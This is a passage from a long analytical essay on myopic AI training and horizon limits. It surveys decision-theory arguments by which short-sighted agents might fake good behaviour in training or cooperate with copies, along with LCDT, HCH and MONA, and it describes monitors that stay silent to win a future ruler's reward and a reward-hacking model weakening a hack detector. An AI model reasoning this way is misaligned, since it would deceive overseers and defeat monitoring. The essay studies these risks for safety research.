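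Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reached a more cautious conclusion with a stricter definition. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made it choose "an" less often, and strengthening such representations corrected many of its errors.

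Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models, when writing rhyming couplets, often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom built the line towards it. Maar and colleagues included models from the same family and concluded that planning is universal. Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Adding a strong signal shows that a model can use information about a coming rhyme, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model does so without that signal. The test with the missing ending does not depend on such a signal, but it does not identify the mechanism. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes a place in the network where researchers can read off the coming rhyme from a place where replacing the internal state changes the rhyme. Only the second shows that the model uses the information there.

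All this planning covers a line of verse or less, and it gives no sign of an aim that outlasts the text. But it does refute the idea that a system trained to predict one token at a time can only think one token ahead. Hanna and Ameisen see a possible safety risk in planning that a model never writes down, because the model could use it to scheme without alerting people who monitor its output. They found that planning increased with model size. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may well plan further ahead than these experiments could show.

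## How a short-sighted agent can reason its way to serving the future

Even if training succeeds in producing an agent that wants only reward in the present episode, the agent could still give up some of that reward if it reasoned that doing so would get it more. *Open Problems with Myopia* explores this with a button game, in which pressing brings 1 now and −10 in the next episode. A fully myopic agent seems bound to press, but its predecessor faced the same button and, by pressing, would have left it with the −10.

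### Expecting its other selves to choose alike

The agent's reward depends on its own choice and on its predecessor's:

| Previous agent | Reward for pressing now | Reward for refraining now |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | −9 | −10 |
| Refrained | 1 | 0 |

In both rows, pressing is worth 1 more than refraining, and the agent can't change the previous episode because it is over. Under causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause, the agent should therefore press.

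Now suppose the agent knows that the same network, with the same goal, made the previous choice. Its predecessor probably reasoned the same way, and if so, the two choices almost certainly match. The agent is then comparing a world where everyone presses, which gives it −9, with one where everyone refrains, which gives it 0. Refraining is better by 9, although no agent ever receives that difference as a reward. Xu and Hubinger call this superrationality, and also describe it as a deal between agents that never communicate, in which each refrains if and only if the one before it did. They also write that such an agent might "press the button", but the argument requires it to refrain.

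Refraining can be better even if the agent is far from certain that its predecessor chose as it does. If it puts the probability of a match at q, pressing is worth 1 − 10q on average and refraining is worth −10(1 − q), so refraining is better once q is above 0.55. In the hidden-incentives study, selection among many agents produced cooperation in a game with much the same structure, whereas here the agent cooperates through reasoning alone.

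The argument is weaker if agents know their place in the sequence. The first agent has no predecessor, so it presses, since it gets 1 by pressing and 0 by refraining. The second can work this out, so it learns nothing new about the first from its own choice, and it presses too. The same reasoning applies to the third and everyone after it.

The reward of 9 also has no clear counterpart in real deception. A system that fakes good behaviour gives up something now so that later versions can keep its goals. Xu and Hubinger suggest that its reward is existing at all, because a large training update would have replaced it if earlier versions had misbehaved openly. The reward could also be a small chance of deployment, which the system might value enormously.

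### Not knowing which step it is in

A change to the button makes uncertainty about position enough by itself. Pressing still gives 1, but now it costs every agent after step 1,000 a reward of 10, including the agent that pressed if it is one of them. At step 5, pressing is worth 1. At step 1,005, it is worth 1 − 10 = −9. An agent that puts probability p on being past step 1,000 values pressing at

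(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−9) = 1 − 10p

so it refrains when p is above 10%. If a run lasts 1,100 steps and the agent considers every step equally likely, p is about 9% and it presses. If the run lasts 1,200 steps, p is about 17% and it refrains. An agent that is actually at step 5 refrains as well, and so protects later agents it cares nothing about.

Causal decision theory leads to the same choice, because a late agent immediately loses 10 by pressing. If the agent also expects the others to choose as it does, and the losses add up, a much smaller chance of being late is enough to make it refrain. A late agent would then lose about 10,000 in total from at least 1,000 earlier presses, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of being late would be enough.

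Xu and Hubinger make the same point with a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each try to cooperate or defect, but half the time the game swaps their actions, so each is rewarded as if they had done what the other tried to do. The table gives Alice's reward without swapping and her average reward with it.

| Alice tries to | Bob tries to | Without swapping | With swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
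| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |

With swapping, Alice does better by cooperating, whatever Bob does, even though she still cares only about her own present reward. The game as Xu and Hubinger wrote it isn't quite a prisoner's dilemma, because without swapping Alice gets −1 against a defector whether she cooperates or defects. Raising the reward for mutual defection to 0 fixes this without changing the conclusion. Alice should then cooperate whenever the chance of a swap is above one third. Xu and Hubinger compare her position to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people who don't know what place they will have in a society have selfish reasons to make it fair.

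The obvious uncertainty for an AI system is whether it is in training or in use. A system that can't tell might behave well in training because it expects to gain more from misbehaving later than it loses now. The same uncertainty could also be harmless if the system wants only reward. Such a system might act as though it were still in training even when it is in use and nobody computes reward, because its choices can earn reward only if it is in training.

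### Deferring to a predecessor

In another variant, the agent has two buttons. STOP ends the whole run and gives the agent 1. DEFERENCE costs the agent 1 and gives 10 to the agent of the previous episode. On these payoffs alone, the agent does better by 2 if it presses STOP. But the previous agent may have wanted to find out what a successor would do before allowing one to exist, perhaps by simulating it. The agent making the choice could be that simulation, in which case pressing STOP would mean that it never exists outside the simulation.

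Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that it is real and that it is a simulation. Deferring lowers its reward by 2 if it is real and brings it into existence if it is a simulation, so it should defer if it values existing at more than 2. Xu and Hubinger don't put a value on existing, and the game's rewards don't obviously provide one, because an agent that comes into existence only to defer ends up with −1. Existing has to bring something more, such as the 10 that the agent's own successor would send back by deferring in turn, for a total of 9.

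Decision theorists call problems of this kind counterfactual muggings. An agent that follows updateless decision theory can decide to defer even when it is certain that it is real. Under that theory, an agent follows whichever policy would have been best to adopt before it learned anything about its situation, and here a policy of deferring gets the agent created. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the idea behind such theories as something like "cooperating with your past self", and in this game that description is almost literally true.

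The predecessor may not need a simulation, since it could reason about what its successor would do. Xu and Hubinger imagine a system in use that considers whether it would exist if it were the kind of system that ignored its earlier versions' goals. It might then serve those goals, particularly if it could do so partially and without giving up much.

### A deliberately limited decision theory

Xu and Hubinger think most of these problems arise because the agent is too smart, so one remedy is an agent that cannot follow such arguments. They call the idea "dumb decision theory" and set five requirements for an agent that uses it:

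1. It always defects against copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma.
2. It cheats on deals that rest only on agents predicting each other, and it cannot bind itself in advance.
3. It never reasons about which agent or step it might be, because it always thinks it knows.
4. It never accepts a counterfactual mugging, so it presses STOP.
5. It never turns itself into an agent without these limits, and never builds one.

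By their account, causal decision theory meets requirements 1, 2 and 4 and might meet 3. But whether it meets 4 seems to depend on requirement 3. A causal agent that suspects it is a simulation has an ordinary causal reason to defer, because its choice would affect what the predecessor does next.

They argue that causal decision theory fails requirement 5 because updateless agents earn more in many of these problems, so a causal agent would gain by becoming updateless. An agent that values only reward in the present episode would gain only if the change brings it reward before the episode ends. That could happen if someone inspected how it makes decisions and rewarded it immediately.

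A commenter found requirement 3 too weak as written, because an agent can be sure both of who it is and that it lives in a simulation. Developers would need to give it a much more specific belief, roughly that people created it and that no other intelligence arranged for those people to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone can shape an AI system's beliefs so precisely, and expected that ensuring the system uses the limited decision theory would be about as hard as aligning it.

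Xu and Hubinger hoped that BoMAI, the sealed-room agent, might escape the problem because it plans with only its most probable model of the world. The commenter replied that this helps an agent that thinks it might be in a simulation but probably isn't. If the agent's most probable model is of a simulation, it plans only for that simulation.

### Cutting the agent off from other agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, proposes a single rule instead of a list of refusals. LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". The agent has a causal model, a diagram of arrows like the one in the safety argument for MONA. Before it compares its options, it deletes the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions.

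The other agents stay in the model, but they respond to a fixed guess about what the agent will do, not to what it actually chooses. The deletion applies only while the agent is deciding, so at other times it can learn accurately how people react to it.

In one test problem, the agent has to copy a person's choices over several rounds. If it gets every early round wrong, the person will copy the agent in the last round; otherwise the person will choose at random between two actions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of nine early matches is worth 1 point and the last is worth 100. Copying faithfully earns 9 + 50 = 59 points on average, while failing the early rounds on purpose earns 100, so an ordinary causal agent fails them. An LCDT agent believes it can't affect the person's last choice, so it has no reason to give up the early points.

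A second problem is closer to deception. The agent passes through training stages, where an overseer is watching and defecting earns 1 and ends the run, and then through deployment stages, where nobody is watching and defecting earns 4. Cooperating moves it on to the next stage, and it never remembers how far it has come. With one stage of each kind, always defecting earns 1. The best policy is to defect with probability 5/8, which earns about 1.56 on average and gets the agent past the overseer three times in eight. (Shimi and Hubinger give the probability as one third, which is the answer to the classic version of this puzzle, with different payoffs.)

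An LCDT agent believes its choice cannot influence the overseer, so it has no preference about what it does in training, and in deployment it prefers to defect. Since it can't tell the two stages apart, it always defects, and people catch it in training. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because they would rather see a bad incentive early than have the agent hide it.

The rule handles some of the button cases but not all. An LCDT agent presses the original button because it ignores what its choice implies about its predecessor's. It presses STOP because a simulated choice matters only through the predecessor's decision, and the rule removes the link between the two. But if pressing penalizes every agent after step 1,000, a late agent bears the penalty directly, with no other decision in between. An LCDT agent that assigned more than a 10% probability to being late would still not press.

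### What the cut costs

The main drawback is that an LCDT agent has no reason to tell anyone anything. Shimi and Hubinger admit that it couldn't even ask a person to open a door. If a person judges its actions and supplies its reward, the agent rates every action equally. MONA relies on an overseer's approval, so it could not use such an agent unless a fixed formula calculated that approval. A commenter made a similar point about reinforcement learning in general, but expected LCDT to work well when a sensor supplies the reward and the people nearby are only bystanders. The agent would then have much less reason to manipulate them.

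Shimi and Hubinger also tried a milder rule that lets the agent's influence pass through one other decision before it is cut off. Even that much influence makes the agent fail on purpose again in the copying problem. They expect LCDT agents to be useful mainly as simulators of people or groups, since simulating someone accurately doesn't require influencing anyone.

The rule also works only if the agent's model marks which parts of the world are agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of interacting parts, none of which counts as an agent, the rule has no arrow to delete and doesn't stop the agent from deceiving that person. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the agent to label things as people do, because people tend to see too many agents rather than too few.

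Even with a correctly labelled model, an LCDT agent can still make some long-term plans. It could start building a paperclip factory if its fixed guess about its own future is that it will continue the work, and if the result doesn't depend on anyone else's decisions. Developers could set that guess so that the agent always expects to do nothing after the present step, but then it would have no reason to begin anything that takes more than one step, including most useful work.

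The commenter who discussed sensors also imagined a footballer facing a goalkeeper who has learned to expect shots to the left. An LCDT agent playing the footballer can predict the dive and shoot right. It can exploit the goalkeeper's false expectation, though it has no reason to create one. Someone replied that this hardly counts as deception, because the shot reveals what the agent wants. The commenter still thought LCDT would suppress some deception but wasn't clearly better than a time limit or heavy discounting.

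### Rewards from whoever is in charge later

All of these arguments assume that the reward for a step is final once the episode ends. In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers systems that doubt this. Whoever ends up in power could use a small amount of resources to reward AI systems for having helped, either by rewarding their past actions retroactively or by running simulations in which helpful choices are rewarded. A system that expects this might start working for a future ruler who has never communicated with it. Mallen returns to the idea in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026).

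A short horizon may not prevent this, as the button example shows. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 now, but the agent believes that someone might later raise its reward for this step by 1,000 if it refrains. It should refrain if it thinks that increase is more than 0.1% likely. A discount factor of 0 makes no difference, because the extra reward belongs to the present step even though it arrives years later. BoMAI's designers worried about a similar ambiguity over stored rewards.

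By contrast, *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability*, an essay on AI systems that covertly serve an outside party, lists caring about reward beyond the current episode as a likely precondition for such influence, and suggests that a sufficiently myopic system might not respond to distant parties at all. Which view is right seems to depend on what the system has learned to count as reward for the present step. Rewards given later matter to a system that wants its record to show a high number, but not to one that wants the score that training actually used to adjust it.

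Mallen calls the threat plausible but quite uncertain, and expects it to matter most where a system's decision could affect who holds power. Suppose a developer uses one AI system to monitor another. A monitor that seeks only reward would normally report misbehaviour, because reporting earns reward now. But if it expects the misbehaving system to take over and reward those who kept quiet, it has a reason not to report.

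Redwood Research suggests several countermeasures. Developers could satisfy most of such a system's goals as long as it appears to cooperate, so that outsiders have less to offer. They could train several copies in situations that look identical, with rewards designed by different people, and use only the copy trained on the developers' own rewards. They could also read the system's written reasoning and reject any answer that takes an outsider's incentives into account. Convincing the system that the developers will stay in charge might help, but doing so with false information would probably make its strategic advice worse.

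### What training encourages

A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* later asks which of the requirements for a limited decision theory current training already favours. The commenter assumes a system that seeks reward and doesn't try to protect its goals from training. Because the usual methods reward individual actions and not whole policies, training on games of this kind should teach such a system to defect against its copies, break promises once it has collected the benefit, and refuse counterfactual muggings, provided the training includes relevant situations.

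The commenter is less hopeful about the other two requirements. Training puts little or no pressure on a system to stop wondering whether it is in a simulation. A system that thinks someone is simulating it to see whether it earns high reward will behave the same as one that simply wants high reward, so training has nothing to correct. The other requirement is that the system never change itself into something else, but the commenter expects it to end up with long-term values if it reasons for long enough.

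*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) describes one way this could happen. A system that wants reward for itself needs some idea of what "itself" covers. If "itself" means every copy with the same weights, it includes the agent in the next episode, and refraining from the button is self-interest. The essay speculates that a system might, on reflection, find the boundary between episodes arbitrary or come to sympathise with its other copies. The change to the network could be small, because the system would still want reward and would only broaden its idea of who receives it.

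Training can work against a concern for later episodes if episodes affect one another. For example, some developers train a model to confess, in a separate episode, to any cheating it did in the previous one. A model that cares about reward in later episodes might keep quiet so that the developers don't close the loophole, but it would then score worse on the confession. Training could then narrow the model's concern to the present episode or teach it to hide the wider concern. For systems in the near future that pursue reward for its own sake, the essay gives a 55% chance to concern only for the present episode, 25% to a wider concern that the system hides during training, and 20% to a wider concern that it doesn't hide. These are one group's guesses, and they depend heavily on how much future training lets episodes interact.

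### How much of this has appeared in trained systems

Most of these arguments assume reward-seeking, and researchers have found evidence of it. Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A model that cheats on a test may never have thought about reward, whereas a reward-seeker works out what would earn a high score and does that, even if it means not cheating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs and comparing their behavior. In a training run of OpenAI's o3, later versions of the model sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably seek reward for its own sake, rather than pleasing their overseers now to achieve something else later.

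The closest example of a model serving another episode involves one that researchers had deliberately trained to reward-hack. When asked to write instructions for a classifier that detects reward hacking, it reasoned about how to make the classifier subtly weaker, although nobody would apply the classifier to that episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* treats this as weak evidence of concern beyond the episode, since the behaviour didn't arise in ordinary training. It also notes a sign of narrower concern in Claude 4.6 Opus, which sometimes expresses worry about a conversation ending, as if it thought of itself as that one conversation.

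Neither example shows a model giving up reward because it expects its copies to make the same choice, is unsure which step it is in, or hopes for payment from a future ruler. Redwood Research lists some of the missing experiments, such as checking whether reward-seeking monitors consider who will control their reward later, and how they respond to the idea that someone is simulating them to test their obedience. Researchers could also give a trained reward-seeker the button game, though a model that refrains might only be imitating, which is also a problem with the test Krueger suggested for language models.

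## Whether short-sighted systems can do long-range work

Even a system that stayed short-sighted through training and reflection would not help with containment if people chose to use a far-sighted one instead. Many of the results people want from AI come slowly, such as a company's profits next year or a drug that works after a decade of trials. The argument for short-sighted systems is that they can contribute to such projects without caring how the projects turn out. A bricklayer who cares only about placing the next brick according to the plan can help build a cathedral, as long as somebody has drawn the plan.

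### Long projects made of short jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent with its own aims. Each service would deliver a specific result, such as a translated document or a proposed design for a part, within limited time and resources. People would combine these results into larger projects, and no single service would need to care how the whole project turned out.

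Carlsmith makes a similar case for research on AI safety. AI systems could write papers under close supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs in code and attack other systems to test their security, none of which seems to require long-term goals. Carlsmith also expects the period in which this research matters most to be worryingly short, so the whole project might be short too. People would be the ones to care about the distant future, by reasoning about what each proposal would do.

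Carlsmith points out that developers already want models to avoid distant harms, for instance by refusing to help with a bomb that won't go off for ten years. A short-sighted model can learn to refuse, because refusing can earn reward immediately. But if it proposes a cheap industrial process that will contaminate groundwater in forty years, it has no reason to mention the contamination unless someone rewards it for considering such harms. People would have to foresee the harm themselves, which is a lot to ask.

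### Imitating a tree of people

Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) proposes a way to get much more foresight into a single answer. ("Prosaic" here means using current machine-learning methods.) The system's only goal would be to produce the answer that a certain imaginary group of people would give. The group is called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Paul Christiano defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which first appeared in 2016:

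1. A person, Hugh, receives a question and has a machine that answers questions.
2. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the same machine.
3. Any question Hugh puts to the machine therefore goes, in effect, to a copy of Hugh, who can consult further copies.

The scheme works only if the questions get smaller, because if every copy passed its question on unchanged, none would do any work. A commenter gave the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but could if three simpler results, A, B and C, were true, so he asks about each. The copy working on A splits it into three still simpler results, and a copy further down finds one of these easy and proves it. The copies then pass the proofs back up the tree.

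Another commenter asked what a tree could do if it had ten levels and each person in it had one day to think and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years. Christiano guessed that, with a small extension to the rules, the tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter was doubtful because a day isn't long enough for anyone in the tree to become fluent in calculus.

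The definition also allows more than one pattern of answers, including one in which the machine's reply brainwashes each reader into giving the same reply. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out the bad patterns separately unless the questions eventually run out.

Nobody could run HCH directly, so Hubinger's system would have to predict HCH's answers. If a company asked whether to build a factory, the system might reason about demand thirty years ahead, because HCH would. But it would be trying to match HCH's answer, and would gain nothing if the factory succeeded. Hubinger thinks such a system could be a good chief executive without ever having a reason to deceive anyone.

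### Where the foresight goes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared this proposal to belling the cat, because the rest of it depends on a step that nobody knows how to carry out. His test case was designing a system of molecular machines. The design has to produce particular physical effects over hours and days, so the work is far-sighted even if the parts doing it are short-sighted. Yudkowsky endorsed a commenter's summary of this as a conservation law: if an AI system's plans reliably achieve chosen results far in the future, something in the system must have reasoned about those results.

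Hubinger also accepted the law, and said that any competitive short-sighted system would have to be very good at long-term reasoning. But he argued that a system can reason about distant results purely to work out which action to take now, just as a historian can work out a general's best strategy without wanting the general to win. Yudkowsky asked why such a system wouldn't seize more computing power to imitate HCH better. Hubinger answered that its goal would concern only the action itself, not the state of the world, and cited Alex Turner's proof that the general incentive to gain power disappears for goals of that kind. He conceded that this leaves other problems, such as cooperation between copies, and offered LCDT as evidence that they can be solved.

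John Wentworth, another safety researcher, predicted Yudkowsky's next reply. Yudkowsky would say that if a short-sighted system solves a far-sighted problem by copying HCH, the foresight is now in HCH, which becomes the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part that isn't capable enough. Hubinger thought HCH was safe but agreed that it was probably too weak, and he suggested stronger targets. One was to have the system score each hypothesis by multiplying HCH's judgement of its initial plausibility by how well it fits the data, then output the one with the highest score.

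A commenter arguing Yudkowsky's side said that this only moves the problem. If the target would deceive people, a good imitation will too. If the imitation is too rough to include the deception, it is probably also too rough to include the planning that made the target useful, because both come from reasoning about how to achieve results. Hubinger's answer was to choose a target that wouldn't deceive anyone. That answer is consistent, but the proposal then needs a target that is both safe and highly capable, and Hubinger didn't claim that HCH was one.

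Training is a separate difficulty. Richard Ngo asked why a network trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do HCH's long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would probably produce a system with the wrong goal. His plan relies on tools for inspecting a network early in training to confirm that it is short-sighted, and he expected these tools to be the hardest part. Yudkowsky expected the copies to be imperfect, and the imperfections to become deadly once people used the copies for vast amounts of work.

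Neither side had experimental evidence. The conservation law seems right about reasoning. It shows that a short horizon can't make long-range work easier, because somebody or something still has to know which action is right. But it doesn't show that whatever reasons about a distant result must also want that result.

### Tasks that people cannot do themselves

Yudkowsky's example matters because people don't know how to design such machines. A long-term task that is beyond human ability may seem to need a superhuman system that pursues a distant goal. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight but thinks it overlooks the difference between producing a good plan and recognising one.

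Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year and has no idea how. An AI system proposes a first step, and further steps as circumstances change. It optimizes only for the reward it gets for each proposal, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can reliably tell good steps from bad ones, the system's best way to earn reward is to propose steps that lead to the money. The system then applies superhuman planning to a distant goal, but only through proposals that the person judges to be good.

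The example assumes that the person can judge plans well, which is the hardest part. Someone who can't find a way to make a billion dollars may also be poor at judging one. Carlsmith notes that if the system fools the person, it should produce plans that look good but don't work, not plans for taking over. Such plans would be much less dangerous, but the system would also be much less useful.

Sometimes people can divide a superhuman task into parts that they can check. Donald Hobson, a commenter on Hubinger's post, suggested a way to design molecular machines in which engineers would do all the long-range planning. They would have a computer search every arrangement of 100 atoms in a box one nanometre wide for the one that best transmits a turning force. They would run a similar search for the smallest working logic gate, then copy an existing microprocessor design using those gates. Hobson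 assumed unlimited computing power, so the method isn't practical, but it shows that long-range work doesn't always require an AI system that plans far ahead.

Carlsmith accepts that some tasks may be too hard for people even to check, and that short-sighted systems may be unable to compete with far-sighted ones. A famous move in Go is relevant to the first concern, and recent experiments on training language-model agents are relevant to the second.

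### What a human judge would have made of Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. Daniel Filan, who follows computer Go, disagreed when he interviewed David Lindner. In the video of the match, Lee returns to the table after AlphaGo has played the move, thinks hard, and doesn't treat it as a mistake. The commentators call the move unusual but seem to grasp the idea once they see it. Filan thought a strong amateur would have rated the move poorly, but a top professional of the time might have rated it highly.

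Lindner had expected even an expert to score the move low, because it was so unlike human play. He deferred to Filan on Go and added that a team of experts could debate a move before scoring it. He still expected one-step training to miss some exceptional moves, but he thought it could produce a player well above human level, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them.

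Filan's evidence supports a weaker conclusion than it first seems to. Training favours a move only if the judge prefers it to the alternatives, so recognising that it isn't a blunder is not enough. Suppose the commentators had put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 55% after the expected move and 53% after Move 37. They would have found Move 37 respectable, but an agent trained on their approval would have learned to play the expected move. Filan himself said that the commentators didn't see why Move 37 was the best move.

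Filan offered AI's innovations in opening play as a harder case. Some of these moves look bad to people, who think they know a good reply. The AI answers that reply with something unexpected, and after two or three such exchanges, the first move turns out to have been sound. He estimated that looking about ten moves ahead would often be enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts around 200. A judge who could explore that far would approve of many moves they would reject at a glance.

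Filan proposed an experiment to measure this. Researchers would take a model that plays Go about as well as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but far below professional level. They would train a new Go system one move at a time, using the amateur model's estimate of the chance of winning as the approval for each move, and see how far the new system surpassed the amateur model. A second version could let the amateur model look some moves ahead before judging. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, though Filan warned that training one takes a lot of computing power.

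The result is hard to predict. MONA's theorems guarantee an improvement of unspecified size over an expert whose approval is accurate. But an amateur's estimates contain mistakes, and a system that always picks the highest-rated of a couple of hundred legal moves will tend to pick moves the amateur overrates. It could play little better than the amateur, or even worse. The experiment would measure only how much short-sighted training weakens play, because Go has no flawed reward for the training to protect against.

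### What agents gain from whole-task reward

Hubinger's plan depends on the leading AI company adopting his method and others copying it, as they copied earlier advances in language models. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, replied that the field had adopted those advances because they gave the best results. Pope expected few companies to adopt short-sighted training if it gave worse results, and thought they would tolerate only a small loss in performance.

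The size of the loss would depend partly on what agents learn from being rewarded for a whole task. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this with two open Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were a grid game called FrozenLake, programming, calling software tools and querying databases. They put the smaller model, before and after whole-task training, in identical situations partway through the game and the programming task, and drew 16 actions from each version. The trained version chose better actions in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the game situations.

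The trained version's advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted one, it made the better next move about two-thirds of the time on both tasks. It went on to finish the programming task in 38.5% of cases, against 22.9% for the untrained version. The benefit of training also depended on the number of turns. With the full ten turns, the trained version solved 59.0% of the programming problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 48.3% before training. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, compared with 34.0% before training.

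With whole-task reward, the model thus seems to have learned to persist and recover more than to choose well at each step. During training on the programming task, the average quality of single steps fell while overall success rose. Zhu and colleagues see a risk for financial or database work, where an agent may not be able to undo a bad step. A method that judged every step could be better there. It might also teach recovery, since an overseer can recognise a sensible correction, but only if training includes enough situations where something has gone wrong.

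They also compared ways of assigning credit for the final result. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. GiGPO also compares actions taken from the same situation, and PPO estimates each step's contribution with a value function. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts, averaged over the four tasks and four limits on the number of turns.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
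|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 39.9 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GiGPO | 40.9 | 42.0 |
| PPO | 40.3 | 46.4 |

Assigning credit more finely made little consistent difference. But all three methods pass reward back from the end of the task, so none of them is short-sighted, and the table can't show what a developer would lose by not passing that reward back.

The most relevant result for MONA came from FrozenLake, where the researchers could calculate the exact value of every move, assuming perfect play afterwards. Rewarding the model with these values made it much more reliable when it had few turns. The values are close to the ideal approval in MONA's first theorem, but they can be calculated only because the game is so simple. On the tool-calling task, where no such calculation was available, GiGPO and PPO performed much like GRPO.

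Zhu and colleagues also found a cheaper remedy, which kept whole-task reward but varied the number of turns allowed during training, so the model did not always have enough turns to fix its mistakes. This raised success by an average of 7.5 percentage points at the tightest turn limit and left it roughly unchanged at the full limit. Developers may therefore be able to improve single steps without paying anyone to judge each one, which weakens the commercial case for short-sighted training.

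Developers have their own reasons to reward individual steps. *T2SPO* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that makes a pointless search and then buys the right item. Rewarding the whole task reinforces the search along with the purchase, and the agent learns nothing when every attempt gets the same score. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes an agent that succeeded too rarely to learn well from final results, so its developers added training that rewarded a tool call only if it exactly matched a known correct one. This gives more frequent feedback, but it can't teach the agent a better call than the one on record. According to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of research agents, developers usually combine step rewards with a reward for the final result. They use step rewards to make far-sighted training work better.

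MONA doesn't always reduce performance, and in the coding experiment it led to better programs. Lindner also told Filan that in some experiments the agent learned more efficiently because it found good first steps sooner and then explored from there. He acknowledged that producing the approval takes a lot of resources.

### Work that suits a short horizon

Short-sighted systems look useful enough for work in which people can judge each piece soon after it is done, even if they couldn't have produced it themselves. Finding bugs, suggesting experiments, drafting reports and proposing the next step in a project that people direct all fit, as does much of the safety research on Carlsmith's list. The length of the project matters less than whether a competent reviewer can tell that a given step is good. Lindner suggests letting a research agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead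 of letting it work for a day and judging the result.

The premise is weaker for work like Filan's Go openings, where even experts can't see the point of a step until later. More review can help if an overseer has time to follow the consequences ten moves ahead. It helps less when an opponent is acting during the review, as when an agent defends a computer network against an attack that takes minutes.

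Short-sighted systems are probably weakest where results are quick and cheap to measure, because a competitor can train its own system directly on those results. A trading firm, for example, sees its profit every evening. To use a short-sighted system, it would have to reward trades its managers found sensible and give up the profitable ones that nobody could explain.

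## Whether the same tools can build far-sighted systems

That trading firm would not have to invent anything to get a far-sighted system. It could take the method that produced the short-sighted one, let each evening's profit count towards all of the day's trades, and train again. This is the basis of an objection to horizon limits that holds even if every short-sighted system stays short-sighted. It rests on three claims:

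- The horizon is a setting of the training process, not a separate technology.
- Knowledge and skill that a system gains under a short horizon carry over to a long one.
- Somebody will have a reason to lengthen the horizon.

If all three are true, a horizon limit contains the system it applies to, but not systems others can build with the same methods.

### A setting in the training code

Short-sighted and far-sighted training differed very little in Camera Dropbox, the gridworld where agents learned to block the camera only at longer horizons. Lindner told Filan that the team varied the horizon from 1 step to 50 by changing a single hyperparameter, a number that a developer sets before training. The grid, the boxes, the reward for each box and the learning procedure stayed the same.

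The agents at the two ends of that range differed slightly in more than their horizon. Approval covers only what comes after the cut-off, so extending the horizon to the end of the episode also removes the approval. Heath similarly contrasts the neural-network agent that learns from the environment's reward over the full horizon with the one that learns from approval over a short horizon. If anything, this makes it easier to switch to a far-sighted agent, which can do without approval, the resource-intensive part of MONA.

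In Heath's public version of the code, a configuration file sets the horizon to 1, 4 or "none". The code limits the horizon by cutting each run into short sub-episodes before the learning algorithm processes it, and choosing "none" skips this step. Anyone who installs the package to train the safe agent can therefore also use it to train an agent with no horizon limit.

Converting a trained short-sighted agent into a far-sighted one might be harder than training a new one. Farquhar and colleagues showed that MONA can remove a hack a network has already learned. Getting a MONA-trained agent to learn the hack could take longer, because an agent that always finishes with one box would rarely find the hack by chance unless the developer made it explore more.

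A developer can also lengthen the horizon without changing the number of steps in it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that choosing a horizon is closely related to choosing how much work counts as one step. If a step grows from an hour of work to a week, a one-step horizon also grows to a week, and the agent can then earn reward on Friday for something it set up on Monday.

### What carries over from short-sighted training

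Language models are the best evidence that knowledge learned with a short horizon carries over to systems with a longer one. Pre-training has an optimisation horizon of a single token, yet developers turn the same networks into agents that can work for hours or days. The networks do not have to relearn chemistry or Python when training starts to reward whole tasks.

Short-sighted training also seems to make far-sighted training possible. Lindner recalled that the MONA team had trouble with longer tasks because its language-model agents did not try reasonable strategies. By 2025 he expected training on such tasks to be much easier, partly because newer agents already did sensible things before training began.

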